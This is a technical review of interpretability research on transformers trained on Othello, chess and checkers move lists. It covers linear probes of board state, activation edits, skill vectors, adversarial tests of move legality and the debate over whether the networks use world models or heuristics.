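Suppose a board has two squares, E4 with the vector (1, 0) and E5 with the vector (0, 1). Let both squares use the same state vectors, (1, 1) for "mine", (1, −1) for "yours" and (−1, 0) for "empty". If E4 is mine and E5 is yours, B has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the vector for E4 by B gives the first row. The dot products of that row with the state vectors are 2 for mine, 0 for yours and −1 for empty, so the probe outputs "mine".

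Lee and colleagues' probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per state, and it read the board with 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Two numbers are enough for three states because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. In the trained probe, one main axis separates empty squares from occupied ones and the other separates mine from yours, as in the invented example.

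The 192 directions might be redundant enough to compress in many ways, so a smaller probe isn't automatically evidence of structure. To check this, the researchers compressed the linear probes with a standard method that doesn't use information about squares or states. At the same number of parameters, accuracy fell to 85%, and the method needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. So the directions do share structure based on square and state. This comparison only makes sense for the compressed probe, because with 64 numbers per square, each square can have its own dimension and the new probe becomes another way of writing the linear probes.

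The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. Roughly 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are its neighbours on the board. Li and colleagues had seen a similar grid in their probes' weights, but suspected that it might arise because neighbouring squares tend to have related states. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's activations for the same boards with artificial ones, built by adding up a random vector for every combination of square and state. The distance between two squares in rows and columns predicted 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity for the real activations, 24% for the artificial ones, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured squares. The statistics of the game therefore explain some of the grid, but the network's activations add a good deal more.

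Lee and colleagues also edited the board by swapping one state vector for another and translating the change back into activations. Errors were close to zero, even with several edits at once. However, they tried ten strengths for each edit on every test case, which makes low errors easier to reach than with one fixed strength. Plain linear edits did just as well under these conditions, so the interventions can't show that the network itself represents squares and states separately. The researchers claim only that the directions can be factored this way, and they leave open whether the network uses the factors in its computation.

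### One network, several sets of rules

Another way to study the form of the board is to train one network on games with different rules and see whether it builds a separate board for each. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did this in *MetaOthello* with networks the same size as Othello-GPT. They trained each mixed network on 40 million games, half from one version of Othello and half from another. The move lists had no label for the version being played.

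They compared ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a player flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line. When a move outflanks three discs in a row, the middle one keeps its colour.
- In DelFlank, outflanked discs leave the board altogether, a move is legal on any empty square next to one of the player's own discs, and the starting position is different.
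- Iago has the same rules as Classic but scrambled names for the squares, so that the token for one square in Classic stands for another square in Iago.

All the networks predicted moves almost as well as possible, and linear probes with relative labels could read the boards of every version. Within each mixed network, the researchers then compared the probe directions for Classic with those for the variant. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also looked for the rotation that best lines up the two sets, to see whether they have the same shape but a different orientation.

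| Classic compared with | Similarity | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

The similarities in the right-hand column are measured after the best rotation, which brings even random sets of directions to 0.68. A similarity of 0.98 is still very high compared with that baseline.

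A network might still use similar directions differently, so Chawla and colleagues also edited one game's board with the other game's probe. In the networks that mixed Classic with NoMidFlip or DelFlank, the other game's directions changed the predictions nearly as well as the matching ones. This is surprising for DelFlank, where the directions are only moderately similar. The researchers edited all eight layers, which they say may be more than necessary. Such strong edits could hide smaller differences between the two boards.

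For Iago, they estimated a single rotation of the residual stream from pairs of corresponding games. They gave the network a Classic game, applied the rotation at one layer, and scored the predictions as if the game had been Iago. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means random guessing, and negative scores mean confident errors. The score was −2.9 without the rotation and close to 1 when it was applied at any layer but the last. The network had therefore learned the same board for both vocabularies, with the two representations related by a rotation.

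A shared board is a problem when the rules conflict, because many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction then has to take both boards into account. The mixed network's directions for the two games differ most on the squares where the boards are most likely to disagree. By the last layer, the chance of disagreement accounts for 95% of the variation in how far a square's directions differ. Information about which game is being played forms around layers 4 and 5, in a small group of components. Chawla and colleagues adjusted these components on openings that fit both games, then looked at moves legal in only one of them. Without adjustment, 48% of the probability on such moves went to Classic moves. Adjusting the components towards Classic raised this to 68%, and adjusting them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

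Classic and DelFlank separate much sooner. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect only about 19 to still be legal in Classic after ten moves, so representing both boards for longer would give the network almost no benefit in training. On long sequences that are legal in both games, the Classic probes stayed about 99% accurate, while the DelFlank probes fell to about 67%. When the researchers steered the network towards DelFlank at the second layer, the DelFlank probes' accuracy rose to 77%.

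The networks therefore use one shared format for the board where possible and add separate information where the games' rules differ. It is uncertain how far this extends, because Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, used one architecture, and always mixed two games in equal parts.

### Why directions?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store features as directions in their activations. Nanda and colleagues trace it to 2013 work on word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as that between "man" and "woman". They present Othello-GPT as evidence for the hypothesis because it led to the correct prediction that the apparently nonlinear board representation would have an underlying linear form.

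It is less clear why the network represents the board as directions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that directions are convenient because each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it can combine the directions it needs in one step. A neuron that detects a legal move can add up "this square is empty", "the next is yours" and "the one after is mine". If these facts were stored nonlinearly, the network would first need one or more layers to decode them.

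Other researchers look to the training process. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent itself favours linear representations when a network learns to predict the next token, and proves this for simplified parts of the problem. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the process over time in a small linear network with two binary concepts, such as an object's shape and its colour. They ask whether the direction that separates squares from circles is the same for red objects as for blue ones. Once training is complete, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

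(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly the product of the two concepts appears in the inputs and in the training targets, relative to shape alone. If the product is absent from either, the similarity is 1, and one direction works for all objects.

In the Othello analogy, r (whose disc it is) takes the place of shape, p (whose turn it is) takes the place of the object's colour, and their product is the colour of the disc. Legal moves depend only on the relative board, so the product does not affect the targets, and the formula gives a similarity of 1. This agrees with Nanda's observation that a probe for Black's turns also works on White's. But it is only an analogy, since Othello-GPT is a deep nonlinear network that has to work out r from the moves before it can represent it.

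Some of the best-known proofs about linear representations, including those of the 2024 paper, apply only to the last layer, just before the network converts its activations into predictions (Lee, Canby and colleagues, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). They therefore don't cover the earlier layers, where the Othello board is most accurate. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, since language models represent days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is very hard to refute, because failing to find one feature as a direction is little evidence about any other. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity needs to specify the network, the layer, the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis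 Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Nanda and colleagues are cautious about the word "linear" for a related reason. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the network needs for Newton's law. Similarly, Othello-GPT's representation of the board is linear if each piece is labeled "mine" or "yours", but nonlinear if it is labeled black or white.

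## How does the network compute the board and the legal moves?

A person following a game of Othello from a list of moves would update a board after each move. Each update depends on the one before, so a full game takes 60 updates in a row. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) point out that Othello-GPT can't be updating the board this way because it has only eight layers.

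The network would run out of layers if it built each board from the finished board at the previous position. An attention head can read from earlier positions only what lower layers have written there. If the fifth layer completes the board for move 20, the sixth can build on it at move 21, the seventh at move 22, and the eighth and last at move 23, which leaves no layer for move 24. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues concludes that any board the network takes from earlier positions must be only partly computed.

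Researchers can use linear probes to trace how the network gets around this. Because the residual stream and a linear probe's score are both sums, the score for a statement such as "C4 is mine" can be split into contributions from each attention head and each neuron. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in every layer. At each position, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream there, applies a function that largely suppresses negative values, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

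### Empty squares

Finding the empty squares is easy, because the network only has to collect the moves made so far. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads do this. When a head reads an earlier position, it multiplies the vector there by fixed tables of weights and adds the result to the vector at the current position. They calculated what this adds for each square's token and compared it with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. In effect, once someone has played A4, the heads subtract the "A4 is empty" direction at every later position.

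The result appears in the first layer, where a probe that only separates empty squares from occupied ones is 76.8% accurate just before the attention heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note accompanying the post by Lin and colleagues, describes the circuit in more detail. One head carries forward the square played one move ago, another the square played two moves ago, and further heads appear to cover the rest. The latest move needs no head, since its token is already at the current position. For that move, the first layer has one neuron per square. Each neuron is active only when someone has just played on its square, and it lowers that square's score for "empty". These neurons seem redundant, because the token's own vector could have lowered the score.

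### Colours and flips

Colours are harder to compute. Garg showed that a record of who placed each disc gives about 80% of the board, and the rest depends on flips.

Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other position in the move list. Since the players normally alternate, each of these heads attends to a single player's moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a network of the same design and classified all its heads. Heads of this kind make up 62% of the first layer, almost all of the third and fourth, and 87% of the fifth and sixth, but only about a quarter of the last two. Separating moves by player suits a board labelled "mine" and "yours".

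Jim Maar proposes in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions. Because the labels "mine" and "yours" depend on whose turn it is, a head has to swap them only when it reads from an odd number of moves back. The heads' weights largely matched what Maar expected.

A copied colour is out of date if the disc has flipped since. The heads partly compensate by giving more weight to recent positions, especially those where the disc flipped. In one of Maar's examples, a disc on a central square had turned black at position 16, but the network's early layers still represented it as white at position 18. At position 19, the second layer's heads drew mainly on position 16 and corrected the label to black. A neuron in the same layer then detected that the latest move had flipped the disc back to white.

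To see how much of the heads' output this explains, Maar rebuilt the output for 64,000 games from little more than the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". The rebuilt output agreed with the real one on 81.8% of occupied squares, or 76.8% with the "flipped" direction alone. Guessing between the two colours would agree on roughly half. Maar calls his account a rough approximation, and these results seem to support that description.

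The "flipped" direction comes from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a linear probe to detect which discs had flipped on the latest move. Few squares flip on any one move, so they measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flips and raises few false alarms. The score rises from 74.8 out of 100 after the first layer to a peak of 97.1. To test whether the network uses this direction, they subtracted it for one disc that had just flipped. In the game that opens with F4, that means removing "E4 has flipped", after which the network should predict moves as if E4 were still white. The edit reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486 per case. Editing a disc's colour directly left only 0.10, so the flip signal is probably one of several routes by which a new colour reaches the later layers.

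Cao and colleagues used matched pairs of moves to test how the network responds to flips. They took 1,000 positions in which one legal move flips exactly one disc and another leaves that disc alone. The earlier moves were the same for both, but the probe's odds of "mine" against "yours" for that disc differed by a factor of about a million between the two moves. The network therefore responds to what the move does to the disc, and not only to the moves before it.

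If the network builds the board at later positions from partly finished boards at earlier ones, training should favour computation at one position that is useful only at another. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve that position's own prediction. The myopic network was worse at predicting moves, and probes recovered much less of the board from it. Its training was also unstable, so probes may have recovered less partly because the network never learned the game properly.

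### Legal moves before the full board

If the network computed the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probe classified all 64 squares correctly. For the moves, they applied the network's final step, which converts the residual stream into move probabilities, after every layer. They counted the moves as complete when, in a position with N legal moves, the N most probable moves were exactly the legal ones.

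From about move 30, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The board counted as computed only when all 64 squares were correct, but the trend remained when the requirement was relaxed to 90% of the squares, or to only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

Late in the game, few squares are empty and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to predict legal moves from simple facts, such as whether a square lies on the edge. The probe's accuracy also drops towards the end. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because these shortcuts are enough, or learned the shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board.

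The network still uses the board late in the game. When the researchers edited discs in 1,000 positions after move 30, the network averaged 0.112 errors per case, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suggest that the network may have several circuits for finding legal moves, or that the early layers make a first guess using simple rules and the later layers refine it using the board. Such guesses do form early, since the top move after the first layer is already legal 78.5% of the time.

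Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and measured over 50 games how closely the scores for all moves matched those for the intended board. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect, although the probes are almost perfect there. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the network relies on surface statistics in late positions. Nanda and colleagues edited several layers at once, which makes the network less likely to restore the original disc, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

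A result from Maar may help explain why edits to the last layers have so little effect. When he gave the neurons of the eighth layer only the outputs of the first layer and of the eighth layer's own attention heads, the top prediction was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. Most of what the layers in between had added at the current position was therefore unnecessary, except for what passed through those attention heads.

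### A bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network computes the board by adding up many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually right. They think it may have no general procedure for computing the whole board.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note that accompanies their post, describes one of these rules. A neuron in the second layer activates when a player has just moved at A4, in the top row, and the two squares below it, B4 and C4, are occupied. D4 is one of the four starting squares, so it is never empty. The neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sensible because a move at A4 often outflanks discs down that column. But the rule can be wrong, because it doesn't depend on the colours of those discs and the move may have flipped discs in another direction.

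The conditions come from the first layer. The neuron that detects a move at A4 activates the second-layer neuron, and another first-layer neuron suppresses it if nobody has played B4 yet. Three attention heads supply the information about B4.

In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 was not "yours" after the move at A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive, as it should. In the other seven, at least one square was "mine", and the neuron pushed its label in the wrong direction. The network's labels for these squares often took longer to settle, but they were right by the fifth layer in every game. In the game where the rule was first found, it accounted for only 20–25% of the change in C4's label, so other neurons must have caused the rest.

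Lin and colleagues also found neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a move legal. A move in a corner can outflank one to six discs along any of three lines, which makes 18 patterns, and the whole board has 1,036. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99. Those in the fifth to seventh layers alone cover 75.2% of all patterns.

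Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that the neurons overlap a good deal. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues think that the last-layer neurons even out the predictions, since every legal move is equally likely in the random training games.

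Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. A corner move can't be legal in the first few turns but often is near the end, so the move number helps predict legal moves even without a representation of the board.

The network's small error rate is consistent with it using imperfect rules, because a program that applied the rules of Othello exactly would never predict an illegal move. Still, Lin and colleagues call their report interim and say they can't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the imperfect rules.

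Maar tried to confirm a similar account of flipping and failed. He matched neurons to rules of the form "flip the discs in this direction, up to this square". For each move, he then held every neuron at its average activity except the neurons whose rule applied. This flipped the right discs no better than holding all the neurons at their averages, except in later layers, where many neurons counted as matching. Maar considers this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, but adds that he tested only one kind of rule and may have had a bug in his code.

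### Finding the rules automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search by hand with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For a neuron that detects when C2 is legal along its row, the questions might be whether C2 is empty, whether C3 is yours and whether C4 is mine. The researchers fitted one tree to each neuron on 6,000 games, with at most four questions leading to each prediction. The questions could concern the state of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move had flipped.

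In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The trees fit the neurons less well in the early layers, where the neurons seem to build up a representation of the board in a more distributed way.

To test whether the trees capture what these neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, its accuracy dropped sharply, most of all for the sixth and seventh layers.

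In a more specific test, they chose two lines for each of the 60 playable squares that can make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons whose trees matched one of those lines. If the trees are right, this should lower the move's probability much more when the move is legal along the matching line than when it is legal along the other.

| Effect on the move | All squares, matching line | All squares, other line | 48 outer squares, matching line | 48 outer squares, other line |
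|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The average fall in probability is about twice as large for the matching line. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger, but that is true only of the bottom two rows, and only when the 12 squares around the centre are excluded. The neurons contribute to the moves that their trees describe, but in about 70% of cases the move keeps more than a tenth of its probability, which means much of the mechanism is still unidentified.

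### Can local rules amount to a world model?

Local rules are evidence against a world model only if they compute the legal moves directly from the moves played so far, without computing the board. If some rules compute the board and others use it to find the legal moves, the network has a state representation, even if the computation is messy.

Most of the evidence suggests that the network computes the board state and uses it to find the legal moves. The A4 neuron adds to the same directions that probes read. The neurons that detect legal moves respond to combinations of square states, and their input weights line up with the probe directions for particular squares. Editing activations along those directions changes the predicted moves even on boards that no game could reach, where rules based on familiar move sequences would help little.

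Singh and colleagues also looked for a second copy of the board that the network might be using instead. After the sixth layer, they erased the probe's directions for each square and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states. This rules out another linear copy at that point in the network, but not a nonlinear one.

The network also needs fewer rules if it computes the board first and uses it to find the legal moves. A rule that corrects the colour of C4 helps with every legal move whose line passes through C4. Without the board, the network would need separate rules for the many move sequences that leave C4 in that colour.

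There is also some evidence that networks bypass the board when predicting moves. The neurons that track the move number don't need the board, and the shortcuts in late positions may not need it either. Hazineh and colleagues also trained a network with one layer and one attention head, whose top predictions were legal about 95% of the time. Probes could read most of the board from one-layer networks, but editing it didn't change the predicted moves. This is weaker evidence of bypassing than it seems, because the researchers edited the output of the only layer, so there were no later neurons to turn the edited board into moves. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did.

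Nobody has found a transition model in the network, meaning a component that takes a fully computed board and a move and returns the next board, and the limited number of layers makes one unlikely. The closest thing is the "flipped" direction, which represents the difference between one board and the next, but the network computes it before it has finished computing the board.

Another commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues objects to the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. Someone watching a processor run a compiled program that checks legal moves would see only a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine runs them all at once, the checks no longer have an order, and the algorithm can look like a set of unrelated rules. The commenter proposes asking whether a short description generates all the rules. One does for the 1,036 patterns, since a single sentence of the Othello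 rulebook covers them all. The A4 rule is less tidy because it omits the colours the rulebook requires and depends on later layers to correct it.

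## Do the findings hold for chess and for human games?

In Othello, the network trained on random games tracked the board much better than the one trained on championship games. This limits how far the findings extend, because most of what people want networks to learn can't be generated at random. Karvonen (2024) points out in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that nobody can produce computer code by choosing uniformly among everything that could come next.

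Chess offers billions of games between people, but it is harder to follow than Othello. An Othello square has three possible states, while a chess square has 13, because it is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The usual notation also usually omits the square a piece came from. In "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", the last move puts a white knight on f3, and a reader has to work out that g1 is now empty because only the knight on g1 could have made the move. A network that reads one character at a time must also learn that "N", "f" and "3" together make a single move.

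Chess players are also trying to win, so the likely next move depends on how good they are, but the list of moves doesn't include their ratings.

### Chess-GPT

In a second paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained two transformers, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million games from the public database of the chess site Lichess. Both started from random weights and learned only to predict the next character. Each had a vocabulary of 32 characters and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

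He tested them against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which he puts at about 1300 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish | 46% | 64% |
| Squares that linear probes read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
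| The same for an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |

The networks weren't repeating games from their training data. Karvonen sampled 100 of their games, and by the tenth turn none matched any training game.

He fitted a linear probe for each square at each layer to predict which of the 13 states the square was in. Like Nanda and colleagues, he described pieces as "mine" or "yours", by fitting one set of probes at White's moves and another at Black's. He fitted the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, all new to the network.

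Probes on an untrained network do fairly well because many squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The gap between trained and untrained networks is wider for individual pieces, with F1 scores of at least 0.97 for every piece in the trained networks and between 0.47 and 0.68 in the untrained ones. When *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) excluded empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares, the F1 score of a probe on a chess network fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

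Accuracy per square can still overstate how often the probes get a whole board right. Karvonen's first write-up reported 99.2%, and a commenter on *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* noted that this is consistent with getting only half of all positions entirely right. At 99.6%, the probes misread about one square in every four boards, so at least 74% of positions are free of errors.

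It is less clear that chess networks always represent pieces as "mine" and "yours". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that linear probes for white and black pieces failed, as they had in Othello. But in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) used probes with the same labels to recover the board reliably from their own chess network. That network had 12 layers and was trained on the start-and-end-square notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used. Nobody has established whether the notation or something else explains the disagreement.

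### Erasing a piece

Karvonen tested whether Chess-GPT uses the board by removing a piece from it:

1. He let the network predict a move, such as a white pawn going from c2 to c3.
2. He took that pawn off a copy of the real board. This is the edited board.
3. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the list of moves unchanged.
4. He sampled five new moves from the network and counted how many were legal on the edited board.

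The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The baseline of about 41% isn't zero because the unedited network sometimes chooses a different piece, and such a move is usually legal on both boards.

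After the edit, the network's later layers must have treated the pawn's square as empty at least some of the time. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4% on the real one (middle column), so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal only with the pawn gone. Karvonen's example is a queen moving to the square where the pawn had stood. A high score on the edited board alone would not show that the network uses a board, because subtracting the vector might only make it less likely to move that pawn. Its remaining moves would then nearly all be legal on both boards.

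The edits are less precise in chess than in Othello. About 8% of moves remained illegal, and erasing one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' output. Part of the problem is the choice of edit strength. When Karvonen searched for a strength separately for each move, about 98% of moves were legal, though this is an upper bound because the search used legality to pick the strength.

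The choice of layer matters, as it did in Othello. Editing only one layer of the 8-layer network produced legal moves 7.7% of the time at the first layer, rising to 85.5% at the fifth and falling to 42.5% at the last. The first-layer result is far below the unedited baseline, so that edit mostly did damage, and the last-layer edit had almost no benefit.

Davis and colleagues found a similar result with a network they trained on 94 million Lichess games. The share of the network's probability on continuations that were legal on the board with the piece removed rose from 41.0% without an edit to 88.8% with one. Random vectors of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

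The researchers also edited the network's activations to move pieces instead of erasing them. After the opening moves e2e4 and d7d5, White can capture the pawn on d5, and the network gave that capture 75.8% of its probability. The researchers then put Black's d-pawn back on d7 and its e-pawn on e5, where it blocks the white pawn. After this edit, the network gave almost no probability to moves by the blocked pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. This is a single example, but the edit changed four squares at once and the prediction still fitted the new board.

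By contrast, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and found that in most of them the decoded board played no causal role in predicting moves. One piece of evidence is that, in every network, the direction in the last layer's activations that would most improve the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the one that would most improve the move prediction. In another test, an opponent chose moves to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. When the network trained on Lichess games with the ordinary objective then made an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the decoded board about 81% of the time.

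The second result is hard to reconcile with a network that always uses its internal board representation. The first challenges Karvonen's findings less, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where his own edits also had almost no effect. A network can use the board representation in its middle layers and leave a copy in the residual stream that no later layer uses. Settling the disagreement would require editing the middle layers of the networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained.

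### How a chess network might compute the board

Chess seems to require a different computation from Othello. Pieces never change colour, and an ordinary move changes only two squares. A square holds the last piece to arrive there unless that piece has since left, but the notation Karvonen used usually records only arrivals. If White has two knights and plays "Ne5", the network has to determine which knight moved in order to identify the newly empty square. That depends on where the knights stood, and therefore on earlier moves.

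In the 2025 workshop paper *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei studies a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess games and proposes an algorithm by which the network computes its linear representation of the board.

Karvonen's board-state probes were most accurate after layer 6 of the 8-layer network, but the 16-layer network needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. He had expected a network to compute the board state as early as it could, to leave more layers for choosing a move. The deeper network instead spread the computation over twice as many layers and ended up representing the board slightly more accurately.

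Davis and colleagues tested whether the network represents a position the same way regardless of how the players reached it. They compared activations from sequences that reach the same board through different move orders. These were more similar than activations from randomly paired sequences, and the difference grew with depth, from between 0.5 and 1 standard deviations in the early layers to more than five in some of the last. The deeper layers thus seem to depend more on the position and less on its history. But sequences that lead to the same board usually share many moves, unlike random pairs, so part of the similarity may come from the shared moves. A comparison with sequences that lead to slightly different boards would have been stricter.

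### Estimating the players' skill

Information about the players' skill can help a network predict human moves. Karvonen first fitted a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap is small partly because most players in the data have ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess is close.

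Karvonen therefore had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained copy. Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, unlike the board. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while estimating skill separately, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it picks.

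To test whether the network uses this estimate, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference between the averages is a skill vector. He added this vector to the activations at several layers and at every character of the game to make the network play better, and subtracted it to make the network play worse. Each version then played 5,000 games against the weakest Stockfish setting. In half of the experiments the games started normally, and in the rest they started with 20 random moves.

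| Network and start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal | 5.5% | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| 16 layers, normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| 8 layers, random | 3.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| 16 layers, random | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Karvonen's headline result, a win rate up to 2.6 times higher, is the rise from 16.7% to 43.2% in the bottom row. It applies only to games that began with random moves. In normal games, the win rate rose by about three percentage points for the larger network and five for the smaller one. Karvonen thinks normal games left little room for improvement because the average player in the training data, rated 1690, already plays better than the networks.

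He thinks the gain is larger because 20 random moves look like very bad play, so the network predicts that bad play will continue. When he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began this way, it classified 99.4% as low-skill. If so, the vector corrects the network's estimate of the players' skill and restores ability that the network already had.

A commenter on *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* raised another possibility, that random openings push any two players towards an even result. Karvonen checked this by having a stronger setting of Stockfish play a weaker one. The stronger side scored 81.2% both with and without the 20 random moves, so random openings don't generally erase an advantage.

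Still, the skill vector recovered only about half of the score that the larger network lost when games began with random openings. That network had scored 69.6% in normal games. The vector may be too crude to recover the rest. The network may also track the board less accurately in positions unlike any that people reach, and correcting its estimate of skill would not fix that.

### Why the human games were enough

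Karvonen suspected that the championship Othello network was trained on too few games. He trained chess networks on 16 million games, about 120 times as many, and they developed an accurate internal board that responds to edits. This fits his explanation but doesn't show that the number of games made the difference, because he also changed the game, the notation and, for one network, the size.

Balogh and Jelasity provide a better comparison because their networks all have the same design. They trained some on random chess games and others on games by people or strong chess programs. On the kind of games they had learned from, both groups of networks made legal moves 94.65% to 96.71% of the time after training on 500,000 games, and at least 99.75% of the time after training on 8 to 16 million. So the number of games appears to have mattered much more than their source.

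Games between people have a disadvantage as training data. Balogh and Jelasity note that a network that learns only from sensible moves has no way to tell an illegal move from a merely bad one, since both are rare in its training data. It may also do well by relying on how games usually go. To look for such weaknesses, they had an adversary play White against each network. At every turn, the adversary chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

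The adversary forced an illegal move from the Lichess network in just under 40% of games that began with ten moves from the training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The network's apparent command of the rules therefore depended partly on familiar positions. Training on random games did not solve the problem, because the network that learned from ten million of them made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the same adversary. All these figures are for networks trained with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token.

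Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found the same dependence even in networks that they trained directly to output the correct board. A position counted as correct only if the network got every square right, along with details such as castling rights and the move counters. On human games, their largest networks got at least 99.95% of positions right. On random games of the same length they got between 96.6% and 99.0% right, and on longer random games one of them fell to 61%. Karvonen measured his 99.6% on human games, so his probes might well do worse on random ones.

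### Checkers

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) repeated the experiment with checkers, again training networks to predict one character at a time. It used 22,607 games between people and 16 million random ones. Its linear probes classified each of the 32 playable squares as mine, yours or empty, without distinguishing ordinary pieces from kings.

The results reverse those from Othello. The 8-layer network trained on human games produced almost only legal moves, while the one trained on random games produced very few legal sequences. Yet the probes recovered the board about equally well from both. At best, they read 86.6% of squares correctly in the human-game network and 87.2% in the random-game network, compared with 75.7% in an untrained network.

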